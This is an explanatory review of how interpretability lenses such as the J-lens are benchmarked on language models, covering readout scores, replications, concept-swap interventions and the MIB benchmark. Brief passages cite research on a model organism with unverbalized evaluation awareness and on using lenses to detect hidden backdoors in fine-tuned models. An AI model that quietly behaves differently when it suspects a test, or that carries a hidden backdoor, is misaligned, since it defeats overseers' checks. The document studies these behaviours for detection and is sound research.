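This matters because people want to use lenses when they don't know the answer. Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives, and recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. He also asks for data on how often it misleads. The six sets can't provide this data, because every prompt in them has a concept to find. A lens could do well on all six and still show "blackmail" or "fake" on prompts that have nothing to do with either.

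A benchmark can count false alarms if it includes cases where the concept should be absent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* includes such cases because its model outputs the marker for a suspected test on some prompts and not on others. With the better of two word lists, the J-lens predicted the marker fairly well on WildChat, one of the four benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.821. With the same position and word list, its AUC on another benchmark, Triggers, was 0.516, and the confidence interval included 0.5, the score expected from guessing. These AUCs are a different measure from the area under the pass@k curve, so the two can't be compared.

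The six sets could provide a simpler control. A researcher could check how high "Italy" ranks on the prompts about spiders and sums, where it is irrelevant. If it ranked about as high there as on the boot prompt, its rank on the boot prompt would mean little.

Such a control would have revealed a problem in models that process images. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, built a version of the J-lens for these models and found that the same uninformative tokens ranked near the top for different pictures, well above the name of the object. They attribute this to a large component that the activations for all pictures share. To remove it, they average the activations over a set of ordinary photographs and subtract that average before applying the lens. The problem was smaller at the last position before the answer, where the plain readout worked well, so it may be milder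 for text.

Nanda raises a related doubt about the multilingual set, whose known concepts are English words. The unembedding vectors for English tokens may be slightly longer than those for other languages. Longer vectors give more variable scores, so those tokens reach the top of a list more often. Some of the English in the readouts could therefore come from the unembedding rather than the model's reasoning. But the logit lens uses the same unembedding, so this would probably inflate both lenses' benchmark scores more than the difference between them.

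### How the three lenses compare

On Claude, the J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association, and substantial on multilingual, order of operations, poetry and typo. The tuned lens did worse than both and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry.

The best-of-layers rule may partly explain why the J-lens has only a modest lead on multihop. On the prompt whose steps are "color", "Mars" and "red", the logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in roughly the same upper layers as the J-lens. Earlier than about 58% of the way through the network, the logit lens gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea" where the J-lens is already readable. The score doesn't reflect that difference once "Mars" has ranked high in some later layer.

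Gurnee and colleagues designed both the J-lens and the test, so their result might depend on choices they made. They tried five recipes for computing the average Jacobian, each with a mean and a median, and the scores stayed fairly consistent. The J-lens also beat the other two lenses when the researchers averaged over as few as 10 stretches of text instead of 1,000. If the result depended on careful tuning, these changes would probably have affected it more.

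The tuned lens fails on association and poetry because it learned to rank likely next tokens first, and the token after a period or newline has little to do with the concept. For example, "The" or "It" can follow a passage about a funeral or a football match. In the soldier couplet, the next word is "Prepared", not "fight".

On other kinds of prompt, the tuned lens does show concepts such as "Mars", "big" and "nine", but ranks them below its predictions of the output. With a $K$ of 1000, the logarithmic score still gives nearly half a point to a concept ranked 40th. Output words taking the top few places therefore can't explain why the tuned lens recovered almost nothing on association and poetry, where the concepts must have ranked far down the list.

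Nanda explains the difference between the lenses by what each map approximates. The tuned lens is a form of regression. It learns what the final layer usually contains when an intermediate layer contains, say, "basketball", including whatever the later layers tend to compute from it. The J-lens uses the effect of a very small increase in "basketball", too small to set off that further computation, so it stays closer to what the activation contains now. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses lenses to look for hidden backdoors in models, describes the same contrast as correlational versus causal objectives.

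The sets put the tuned lens at a disadvantage because they exclude any concept that is also the next token, but that exclusion follows from the purpose of the test. People need a lens only for what the output leaves out, since they can see the output itself by running the model to the end.

### Agreement with the next token

Ranking the lenses by how well they predict the model's next token reverses the order, with the tuned lens best and the J-lens worst. Gurnee and colleagues don't count this against the J-lens, and the results on known concepts support this view. The J-lens recovers the concepts more often than the tuned lens does, and interventions along its directions change the model's answers more. Evidently, a lens can be good at predicting the output but much worse at showing the steps towards it, or the reverse.

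Whether the J-lens or the logit lens better predicts the model's next token depends on the model and the layer, so poor next-token prediction should not be treated as a sign of a good lens. The reproduction in *JLence* compared the two on this measure in several small models. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens's top word matched the model's own 10.7% of the time, against 2.7% for the logit lens. The J-lens also did better through the middle layers of Gemma-2-9b, but in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B the logit lens did as well or better.

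Results for variants of the J-lens are also mixed. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* measured how many consecutive layers at the end of the network had the true next token as the lens's top word. It compared this with its count of places where a known concept reached the top ten, averaged over the six sets on Qwen3-8B:

| Effects used to build the J-lens | Final layers agreeing with the next token | Places showing a known concept |
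|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Strongest 20% of position pairs | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Only each position's effect on itself | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Only effects on other positions | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Using only the strongest effects made the lens better at both predicting the next token and showing the concept, and removing each position's effect on itself made it worse at both. The paper concludes that the two abilities improve and worsen together. But a lens built only from each position's effect on itself got better at predicting the next token and worse at showing the concept. Next-token agreement, whether high or low, is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a lens shows intermediate steps.

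### Repeating the test on other models

Two outside studies tested the J-lens on the same six kinds of task. Nanda and two junior colleagues wrote new prompts and used Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on 25 stretches of text. *The Jacobian lens* used the original prompts on Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a lens fitted on 100 stretches of text in about 11 hours on a laptop. The last two columns of the table give the normalised areas from *The Jacobian lens*.

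| Set | J-lens lead over logit lens, Claude | Outcome on new prompts, Qwen 3.6 27B | J-lens, Qwen3.5-0.8B | Logit lens, Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | Substantial | Replicated | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | Substantial | Failed | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multihop | Modest | Ambiguous | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | Substantial | Replicated | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | Modest | Low scores, judged a success by hand | 0.053 | 0.003 |
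| Poetry | Substantial | Failed | 0.039 | 0.031 |

On the small Qwen model, the J-lens scored higher than the logit lens on all six sets, and 1.8 to 2.6 times as high on the top four. The two lowest rows are much weaker evidence because both lenses score close to 0 there, and a lead of 0.008 on 98 poetry prompts is negligible. Without a random reference, it isn't clear that these scores beat chance.

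The area uses only a concept's best rank over layers 1 to 23, so a higher area can't show that the concept becomes readable earlier and in more layers, as *The Jacobian lens* claims. The page's separate layer-by-layer comparison shows where the J-lens does better. At layer 17, where it did best, the J-lens ranked the concept higher than the logit lens did in 59.5% of cases, and the logit lens did at least as well in the rest. In the early layers, the J-lens ranked the concept higher in only 15.8% of cases, so its advantage on this model is concentrated in the middle layers. The page didn't test the tuned lens.

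The results on Qwen 3.6 27B are harder to compare with the original, partly because Nanda's team scored them differently. They used the harmonic mean of the ranks, which is the number of concepts divided by the sum of $1/r$. A lower score is better. For the ranks 1, 4, 40 and 2000, the score is about 3.1, mostly because of the word ranked first. If a quarter of the concepts rank first, the score cannot exceed 4, however badly the lens ranks the others.

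The two measures can therefore disagree about which lens is better. Suppose one lens ranks every concept 10th, and another ranks a quarter of them first and the rest beyond 1000. With a $K$ of 1000, the first lens has the better normalised area, 0.67 to 0.25. The second has the better harmonic mean, just under 4 compared with 10, since lower is better. Someone who checks only the top word might prefer the second lens, while someone who reads long lists might prefer the first.

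Nanda's team added useful baselines: the logit lens's rank for the English concept, the rank of the concept's Chinese token, and the rank of the final answer's token. Checking the answer's rank helps show whether a lens has found the intermediate step or only something closely related to the answer. This was a concern on their multihop prompts, which included pairs such as France and Paris.

In a self-published experiment by a self-described beginner, the logit lens beat the J-lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the small model's lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the J-lens's typical rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still beat it in every layer.

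That comparison measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts, rather than a known intermediate concept. The J-lens was also the worst at this task on Claude, so the result nearly replicates Gurnee and colleagues' finding, although the author presents it as evidence against the method.

A second test in the same experiment is harder to dismiss. It scored the lenses on the tokens one to five places ahead, and the J-lens scored worse at every distance, even though it is supposed to capture effects on later outputs. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from one token ahead to three and stayed wide after that. This may be partly because the exact word three places ahead in ordinary text depends heavily on the words in between, so a lens could correctly show the topic and still score badly. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. Still, the result suggests that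 the J-lens may not work well on every model. Running the six sets on GPT-2 would be a fairer test, at least on the prompts the model can answer.

The GPT-2 experiment also shows that a lens can get a good rank score by favouring the same few tokens regardless of the prompt. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens's matrices made it beat the logit lens in 7 of the 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ever ranked first across the 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas and spaces. The lens still scored well because filler is often the right guess for the next token. It wouldn't score well on the six sets, where the known words, such as "Italy" and "spider", are not filler, but a lens that favoured common nouns might still gain something.

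*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* proposes a successor to the J-lens. The R-lens calculates derivatives differently, aiming to reduce the errors that build up on the way back through the network. Its developers say that it shows intermediate concepts more consistently, finds some that the J-lens misses and produces fewer irrelevant words. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matching pairs of the two lenses for eight models, so researchers can compare them without fitting their own. Running both lenses on the six sets would test the claims about finding concepts. The claim about irrelevant words needs a different test, because removing irrelevant words ranked below the concept would not change pass@k.

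## Testing whether the model uses the step that was found

A lens can show the right concept even when the model does not use it. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with short passages whose language is obvious but never named. In one example, they gave Claude a Spanish passage with four kinds of task. Two required the model to name the language or reason from it, for instance by naming a famous author who wrote in it. The other two required it only to continue the passage or to say whether the passage switched languages partway through. Across eight such passages, the language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four tasks.

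The researchers then replaced the "Spanish" component of the activations with a "French" one. The model's answer for a famous author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. "Spanish" was a correct readout in every task, but it was a by-product when the model continued the text, because the model's choice of language must have depended on something other than the component the lens had found.

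Readout scores such as pass@k can't distinguish these cases. Researchers can tell them apart with an intervention, in which they change an activation partway through the network, let the remaining layers run, and observe the effect on the answer.

### Removing a concept

The simplest intervention is ablation. Every lens implies a vector for each vocabulary item at each layer. For the J-lens, these vectors are the rows of $W_U J_\ell$. To ablate "Italy", a researcher subtracts the part of the activation $h$ that lies along the vector $v$ for "Italy":

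$$h' = h-\frac{v\cdot h}{v\cdot v}\,v.$$

Everything at right angles to $v$ stays the same. The model finishes its computation from $h'$, and the researcher uses KL divergence to compare the new next-token probabilities $\tilde p$ with the original ones $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\tilde p)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{\tilde p(x)}.$$

If nothing in the later layers depends on that direction, the divergence is 0.

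Gurnee and colleagues ablated each lens's own vector for the known concept. On the multihop prompts, removing the J-lens vector caused about twice as much divergence as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. So the J-lens ranks "Italy" higher and also finds a direction that affects the output more.

Their account is unclear about where they ablate. In the description of the method, they ablate at the readout position, but in the caption to the results, they ablate at every position, or every position except the target in the poetry set. Anyone repeating the test needs to know which is correct, because removing "Italy" at the word "boot" may leave it in place at the word "is".

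A large divergence shows that the output depended on the direction, but not why. The ablation may have removed information about the country, or $v$ may overlap with other information that the model needs. A broader ablation gives some evidence against general damage. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less at most positions, and scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed.

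### Exchanging one concept for another

A coordinate swap is a stricter test, because it predicts a particular new answer. Suppose a researcher wants to exchange "France" for "China". The two vectors overlap, since both stand for countries, so simply measuring the activation along each of them would count the shared part twice. Gurnee and colleagues instead put the vectors side by side in a matrix $V=[v_{\text{France}}\;\,v_{\text{China}}]$ and use its pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ to find how much of each is needed to reproduce the activation's component in the plane they span:

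$$c=V^\dagger h,\qquad h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If the activation contains 5 units of "France" and 1 of "China", it contains 1 and 5 after the swap, and nothing outside the plane of those two directions changes. A double-strength swap doubles these changes, giving −3 and 9.

On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer from "8" to "6". On the Chinese question about the opposite of "small", replacing the English words "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The step that determined the Chinese answer was therefore accessible through English words.

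Gurnee and colleagues then ran the swap on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true concept. A swap succeeded if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 prompts, the gap between Haiku and the two larger models could be chance. In a separate comparison of the lenses, swaps along J-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors on all three models.

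The researchers also tested whether one swap works for many different questions. They applied the same France–China swap to prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", and the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. They repeated this with months, animals and number words, using four questions per category and twelve swaps per question.

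| Category | Successful swaps at normal strength |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| **All** | **76 of 192** |

Doubling the strength raised the total to 101. Swaps involving months worked more often than those involving animals, which rarely worked. The swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

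The country result is impressive and shows that several different computations use the same vector, but it doesn't test unspoken steps, because "France" appears in the prompt. The 50 two-step prompts are better evidence about intermediate concepts, and the success rate on them is lower.

### Whether "France" only nudges the model towards "Paris"

A successful swap has a rival explanation: the shortcut that Nanda describes for the champagne question, where "France" and "Paris" share a general "Frenchness". If "Paris" is roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities, and "Beijing" is roughly "China" plus the same direction, then

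$$v_{\text{Paris}}-v_{\text{France}}+v_{\text{China}}\approx v_{\text{Beijing}}.$$

Swapping the countries would then turn one answer into the other by simple addition, without the model looking anything up. Getting the right language and continent from the same swap doesn't rule this out, since "French" and "Europe" could be related to "France" in a similar way. A similar problem can arise even without a capital-city direction. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" point in similar directions, swapping the countries also partly swaps the capitals.

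Both versions predict that swapping "Paris" for "Beijing" directly will work about as well as swapping the countries, and at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two kinds of swap over different ranges of layers. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. So in some layers, swapping the country changes the answer, but swapping the answer's own vector has much less effect. Nanda finds this persuasive because a shared "Frenchness" would have made the two swaps about equally effective.

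The argument depends on the J-lens having a good vector for the answer in those earlier layers. If its "Paris" vector were poor there, the answer swap would fail for that reason alone, and the timing would reflect the lens more than the model. A poor vector seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, but ruling it out requires a test that doesn't use lens vectors.

The results on Qwen 3.6 27B are less clear. Nanda's team scored each swap by how much it changed the probability of the new correct answer. Swapping the intermediate concept at first looked weak but effective, but swapping the answer worked better, as the rival explanation predicts. If Nanda is right to attribute this to easy questions with pairs like France and Paris, a successful swap on those prompts is not evidence of two-step reasoning. The multilingual interventions did replicate.

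A benchmark can reduce the problem by choosing steps that don't resemble their answers. "Spider" and "8" are a better pair than "France" and "Paris". Cases where the concept's effect depends on the rest of the prompt are better still. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, Claude is given a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told that the last outcome made it either happy or sad. Claude has to decide whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with one letter. At the final period, the J-lens shows words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these contents between the versions flipped the reply in both directions. "Switch" has no natural connection with "B", which is correct only because the last choice was A. Nanda says he has basically no good alternative explanation for this result.

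Similarly, when the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the rhyming couplet about the soldier, the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme too, which making "light" more likely as the final word would not explain. This suggests that the model was using the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

### Steps that matter in successive layers

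The test that doesn't use lens vectors uses arithmetic. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the order in which 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the J-lens could be a by-product of some other computation, so Gurnee and colleagues checked whether each number affects the answer at the depth where it appears.

They averaged the activations over many prompts in which the first step gives some other value, say 30, and subtracted the average over many prompts in which it gives 21. They then added this difference to the residual stream of the original prompt, at one sampled layer at a time. If the model uses the first result, replacing 21 with 30 should move its answer towards $30\times2+7=67$. They measured the score of the implied answer minus the score of the true answer, 49, so a positive value means that the implied answer now scores higher.

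| Value replaced | Depth at which the replacement changes the answer |
|---|---|
| 21 (first result) | About 71% |
| 42 (second result) | About 79% |
| 49 (final answer) | Last few layers |

Replacing 21 had no effect at earlier or later layers. Later replacements may have had no effect because the model had already doubled 21 and no longer needed it. The bands where replacement did have an effect are also where the J-lens first shows each number at the top. Nanda points out that getting the same bands from simple averages rules out many ways the lens result could be spurious.

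The bands are coarse because the study samples only 25 evenly spaced layers per model, which puts 71% and 79% two samples apart. Nanda notes that the real division may be less sharp than it appears in the graphs. The detailed result also comes from a single form of calculation on Claude.

In swaps on the same calculation, Sonnet 4.5 applied the remaining operations to the number swapped in, which the layer order can't show. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is $63+7$, while replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is $63\times2+7$. If 63 were only a push towards some output, it should push the same way in both cases. Swapping the "doubled" component for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, or $21\times3+7$.

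In the first addition, however, swapping either 17 or 4 had essentially no effect on the answer, even though "seventeen" was readable. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model does this addition outside the part of its activations that the J-lens can read. So on this prompt, the lens shows at least one number that the model apparently doesn't use in its readable form, along with some that it does.

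### Writing the known answer as a causal model

The prompts in the six sets specify which concept the model should compute, but not how it fits into the rest of the computation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms and concepts inside language models. It represents the whole supposed computation as a causal model, a small program with named variables, each calculated from earlier ones. A method then has to find the part of the network that plays the role of one variable.

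For two-digit addition, the causal model is the procedure taught in schools. It adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if the sum is 10 or more, then adds the tens digits and the carry. The carry is the intermediate variable. To test whether a method has found it, researchers use a pair of inputs, a base and a counterfactual. They run the network on the counterfactual and record the features the method picked out. They then run it on the base, overwriting those features with the recorded values. This is called an interchange intervention. They make the same change in the causal model to find out what the answer should become.

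| | Base | Counterfactual | Base with the counterfactual's carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 17 + 25 |
| Carry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 42 | 77 | 32 |

If the network now answers 32, the pair counts as a success. The number 32 is the wrong answer to both sums, so the network is unlikely to produce it by ignoring the change or by copying over the counterfactual's answer. The score is the share of pairs $(b,c)$ in a dataset $D$ on which the altered network $\mathcal N$ and the altered causal model $\mathcal H$ agree:

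$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf 1\big[\mathcal N_{\text{features from }c}(b)=\mathcal H_{\text{variable from }c}(b)\big].$$

An interchange intervention, unlike an ablation, inserts only feature values that the network produces on some input. Mueller and colleagues also discard any example on which the network gets the base or the counterfactual input wrong, so a failure can't be due to the network being unable to do the task.

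Well-chosen pairs of prompts can separate an intermediate step from the answer, which was the difficulty with France and Paris. In one MIB task, the network must identify the colour of an object described in the prompt, choosing from four lettered options. The causal model first finds the position of the right option, then retrieves its letter. Suppose the base prompt labels its options A to D, and the counterfactual prompt labels them W to Z, with the right one second. Transferring the position from the counterfactual to the base should make the network output "B", the base's second letter, whereas transferring the answer should make it output "X". A method that has found the answer instead of the position will therefore fail.

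Some pairs are less discriminating. For addition, half the pairs are random and half always require the output to change. Mueller and colleagues illustrate the second kind with the base 17 + 75 and the counterfactual 11 + 71. Removing the carry from the base changes 92 to 82, which is also the counterfactual's answer. A tool that copies the whole answer across would therefore pass on this pair without finding the carry.

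### What MIB found

The part of MIB that tests causal variables has five tasks. Besides addition and the colour questions, it includes the easier school science questions from the ARC dataset, where the intermediate variable is again the position of the right choice. RAVEL, an earlier benchmark that MIB incorporates, has questions about a city's country, continent or language, and a method must change one of these without changing the others. The last task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, though not every model is used for every task.

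The researchers compared five methods, none of which is a lens. The crudest transfers the entire activation vector. Three others learn which parts of the vector to transfer. One chooses among its individual numbers, one among its principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), and one among the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains new directions to make the interchange interventions succeed.

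The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Answer position (colours), Gemma-2 | City's country, Gemma-2 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 79 (96) | 57 (67) | 31 (37) | 52 (66) |
| Selected individual numbers | 56 (76) | 50 (64) | 33 (45) | 52 (64) |
| Selected principal components | 55 (74) | 51 (62) | 33 (45) | 47 (61) |
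| Selected SAE features | 48 (57) | 48 (56) | 32 (46) | 41 (60) |
| Entire vector | 43 (69) | 49 (57) | 30 (36) | 35 (46) |

DAS did best overall, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that learns its directions from the causal model. Its 96% score on the answer position variable is good evidence that Gemma-2 has something that works like that variable. More surprisingly, SAE features did no better on these tasks than the plain numbers in the vector, even though researchers built SAEs to find meaningful features.

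On the colour questions, transferring the entire vector at the best layer reached 100% for the final answer on all three models. The final answer is an easy target because the late layers already contain it, so the transfer can copy it directly. The intermediate variable is harder, and transferring the entire vector did much worse on it in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

Nobody found the carry convincingly. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as at chance and the Llama-3.1 results as faint signs of success. The raw percentages overstate these results. In about half of the random pairs, the carry is the same in both sums, so an intervention that did nothing would still score about 25% overall. If the remaining pairs resemble the one with 82, copying the whole answer would score about 50%. Llama-3.1's average of 52% could therefore come largely from a method that had found the answer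 rather than the carry, although the best layer's 66% is harder to explain this way.

Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may add in some other way and have no carry variable, or they may represent the carry in a non-linear form that none of these methods can isolate. They attribute the difference between the two models to how each splits up numbers, since only Llama-3.1 treats a multi-digit number as a single token.

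### The 2025 shared task

MIB has public leaderboards, and the BlackboxNLP workshop used it for a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the causal-variable track, with two methods. The team improved significantly on existing methods by mapping activations into a few dimensions or transforming them non-linearly.

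Those gains fit the suggestion that some variables have a non-linear form. But they could also arise because a more flexible map, trained to make interventions succeed, has more ways to do so without matching a variable the model uses. The same concern applies to flexible probes and, to a lesser degree, to DAS.

Three teams entered eight methods in MIB's other track, where the goal is to find a circuit, the set of components and connections that carry out a task. The score measures how much the circuit's behaviour differs from the full model's across many circuit sizes, and 0 is the best possible score. In the original baselines, random circuits scored between 0.69 and 0.75 on the Mary and John sentences. The best method overall, which uses gradients to estimate how important each connection is, scored between 0.00 and 0.04.

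The entrants improved on the baselines partly by combining methods. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* describes averaging several methods' scores for each connection, or taking the highest or lowest, and using a fast method's scores as the starting point for a slower, more precise one. Combining several methods, including the two-stage method, worked best. Another entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: IPE* (2025), traced whole paths through the network instead of single connections. On GPT-2, replacing a path's values with counterfactual ones worked better than ablating the path, but the two did not differ significantly on Qwen-2.5. These methods find where a computation happens, not what concept it involves, so they are only indirectly relevant to reading tools.

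### When an intervention fails

If swapping "Italy" for "Japan" doesn't change "euro" to "yen", the model may have reached its answer without using Italy. The experiments above include examples of most of the other possible explanations.

A swap may fail because it is too weak. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with countries, months, animals and numbers, the model usually kept its original answer when a swap failed, but the implied answer often appeared lower in its ranked list of answers. Doubling the swap's strength produced 25 more successes. Nanda expects errors in a lens to matter more for interventions than for readouts. If the lens vector captures only part of a concept, ablating it leaves the rest in place, and increasing the intervention's strength to compensate also amplifies the vector's errors.

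The model may also hold the concept in a form that the lens's vector misses. Gurnee and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the score of 0 of 48 on number words. Their other explanation is that the model handles small numbers outside the part of its activations that the J-lens reads. The score is consistent with both. Neither explanation should be extended to numbers in general, since computed results such as 21 and 42 did respond to swaps.

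Later layers can also repair the change. To study this, the researchers built a second representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split it into the part that a few J-lens vectors could reproduce, typically 10 to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the concept's J-lens components at their original values throughout, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of its effect had come from later layers writing the new concept back into the J-lens directions. An ablation at a single layer could similarly fail if later layers recompute the concept from what is left.

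Finally, the model may use the concept for a different question, or at a different depth, than the one tested. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a country, such as France, and asked it either to name that country or to name one that the sentence did not describe. Ablating "France" in the earlier of the layers where the J-lens is readable left the model's ability to name it essentially unchanged, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when its task was to avoid it. In those layers, the model seems to use the concept to stop itself from saying the word, which the naming test alone would have missed.

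It is therefore best to report a failed intervention along with the vector, layers, positions and strength used, and the answer it did not control. The failure is stronger evidence that the model skipped the step if the same swap works on similar prompts, greater strength doesn't help, and a vector obtained by another method also fails. MIB's carry result meets part of that standard, since five methods failed to find the carry variable convincingly. But all five look for it in similar ways, and all could miss a carry stored in a non-linear form.

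## Prompts that tell the model what to hold in mind

When a lens fails to find an intermediate concept on a multihop prompt, the model may have taken a shortcut and never represented it. Researchers can reduce that doubt by telling the model what to represent. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, and applied the J-lens at the copied words.

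In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At "ook", the middle piece of "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes came near the top. The lens also showed "fruit", "imagine", "thinking" and "focused", some of which describe the act of thinking rather than its object. In the last few layers, the lens switched to "edly", the piece Claude was about to write.

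Copying makes a good cover task because a model that copies correctly writes the same tokens under every instruction, so any difference between readouts must come from the instruction. Since "edly" has nothing to do with fruit, a lens that only predicts the next token gets no credit.

The weakness is that the prompt contains "citrus fruits", which is very close in meaning to "orange". An arithmetic version is stricter. When the model was told to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens at "ook" showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven" in later layers. Neither number is in the prompt, so a tool that only recovered the instruction would not find them.

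### What each instruction controls for

To measure the effect over many trials, the researchers counted a trial as positive if the target ranked first at any layer and any copied token. Checking so many layers and tokens could produce positives by chance, but the rate was close to zero when the prompt contained no instruction, so chance explains very few of them.

They then compared four ways of bringing up the target, with five to eight phrasings of each:

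| Condition | Wording | What it tests | Result for categories and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | "concentrate on X while you write" | Whether the target appears on request | Highest rate |
| Mention | Names X and gives no instruction | Whether naming the target is enough | Target appears on most trials, modestly below focus |
| Don't think | "do not think about X" | Whether a ban keeps the target out | About the same as mention |
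| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Whether the model can set a named target aside | Well below mention on every model, but above zero |

An instruction test without a mention condition overstates how far the model controls what it represents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target word appears on 0% of trials with no instruction, 70% when the prompt only mentions it, and 80% when the prompt tells the model to focus on it. Comparing only the first and last conditions would attribute all 80 percentage points to the instruction, when mentioning the word accounts for 70 of them and the instruction adds 10.

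The ignore condition is better evidence for control because its prompts also name the target, yet the target appears much less often than when a prompt merely mentions it. Telling the model not to think of the target had little effect. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the "white bear" effect, in which people think of something more when told not to. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda says he was surprised that the instructions worked at all and has no good hypothesis about the mechanism. Without one, it is hard to predict which wordings will suppress a concept.

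Priming is less of a problem for testing a tool than for testing the model's self-control. If mentioning "lemon" puts it into the activations, a tool that reports "lemon" is right. But a prompt that forbids a concept also mentions it, so only prompts that never mention the concept can serve as cases where it should be absent.

A follow-up with 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, supports the same point. The concept reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial, whether the prompt told the model to think about it or not to think about it. When the prompt banned the concept, words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, but neither ever appeared under the positive instruction. In the base model, before its training as an assistant, the figures under the ban were 17% and 30%. The researchers tentatively interpret these words as a sign that the model registers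 its own failure, but they acknowledge that the words may be a response to the ban itself. An answer key listing only the concept would have missed this difference between the two instructions.

### Two thoughts at once

What the model is told to hold in mind doesn't appear at every word it copies, so a benchmark that reads only one word can miss it. When the model was told to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals, the lens showed both at "ook" and neither at "on". When 3² − 2 replaced farm animals in the instructions, the lens showed fruit at "ook" and the answer, 7, at "on".

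This held over many trials. At tokens where one of two concepts was in the top ten, the other was also in the top ten 46% of the time, close to the 53% in a control that took the two readouts from separate prompts. For a concept and a computed answer, the overlap was only 9%, compared with 29% in the control. Over the whole response, the answer reached the top five on 95% of trials when computing it was the only task, and on 72% when the model also had to hold a concept in mind.

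A benchmark that read only "ook" would thus have missed an answer that was readable two tokens later.

### Counting characters

The remaining task asks the model to count silently the characters in each line of a passage as it reads. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens showed "lines" and "length", then "forty", with near misses such as 39 and 41. The score here is precision:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{top-ranked number tokens that match the true width}}{\text{all top-ranked number tokens}}.$$

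On Claude Opus 4.5, precision ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the prompt phrased the instruction. Some prompts used a direct instruction to count the characters, while others used "figure out the column number". The researchers suspect that this task is harder to perform and to specify than the other two. Two teams using the same lens on the same model could have reported scores that differed by a factor of four if each had used a different phrasing.

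Precision also ignores the places where no number ranks first, so a lens that showed one correct number and no others would score 100%. The true width is a doubtful answer key too, because the model can miscount. If it miscounts a line as having 41 characters, a lens that shows "41" has read the model correctly but would be marked wrong.

### The same passage under two questions

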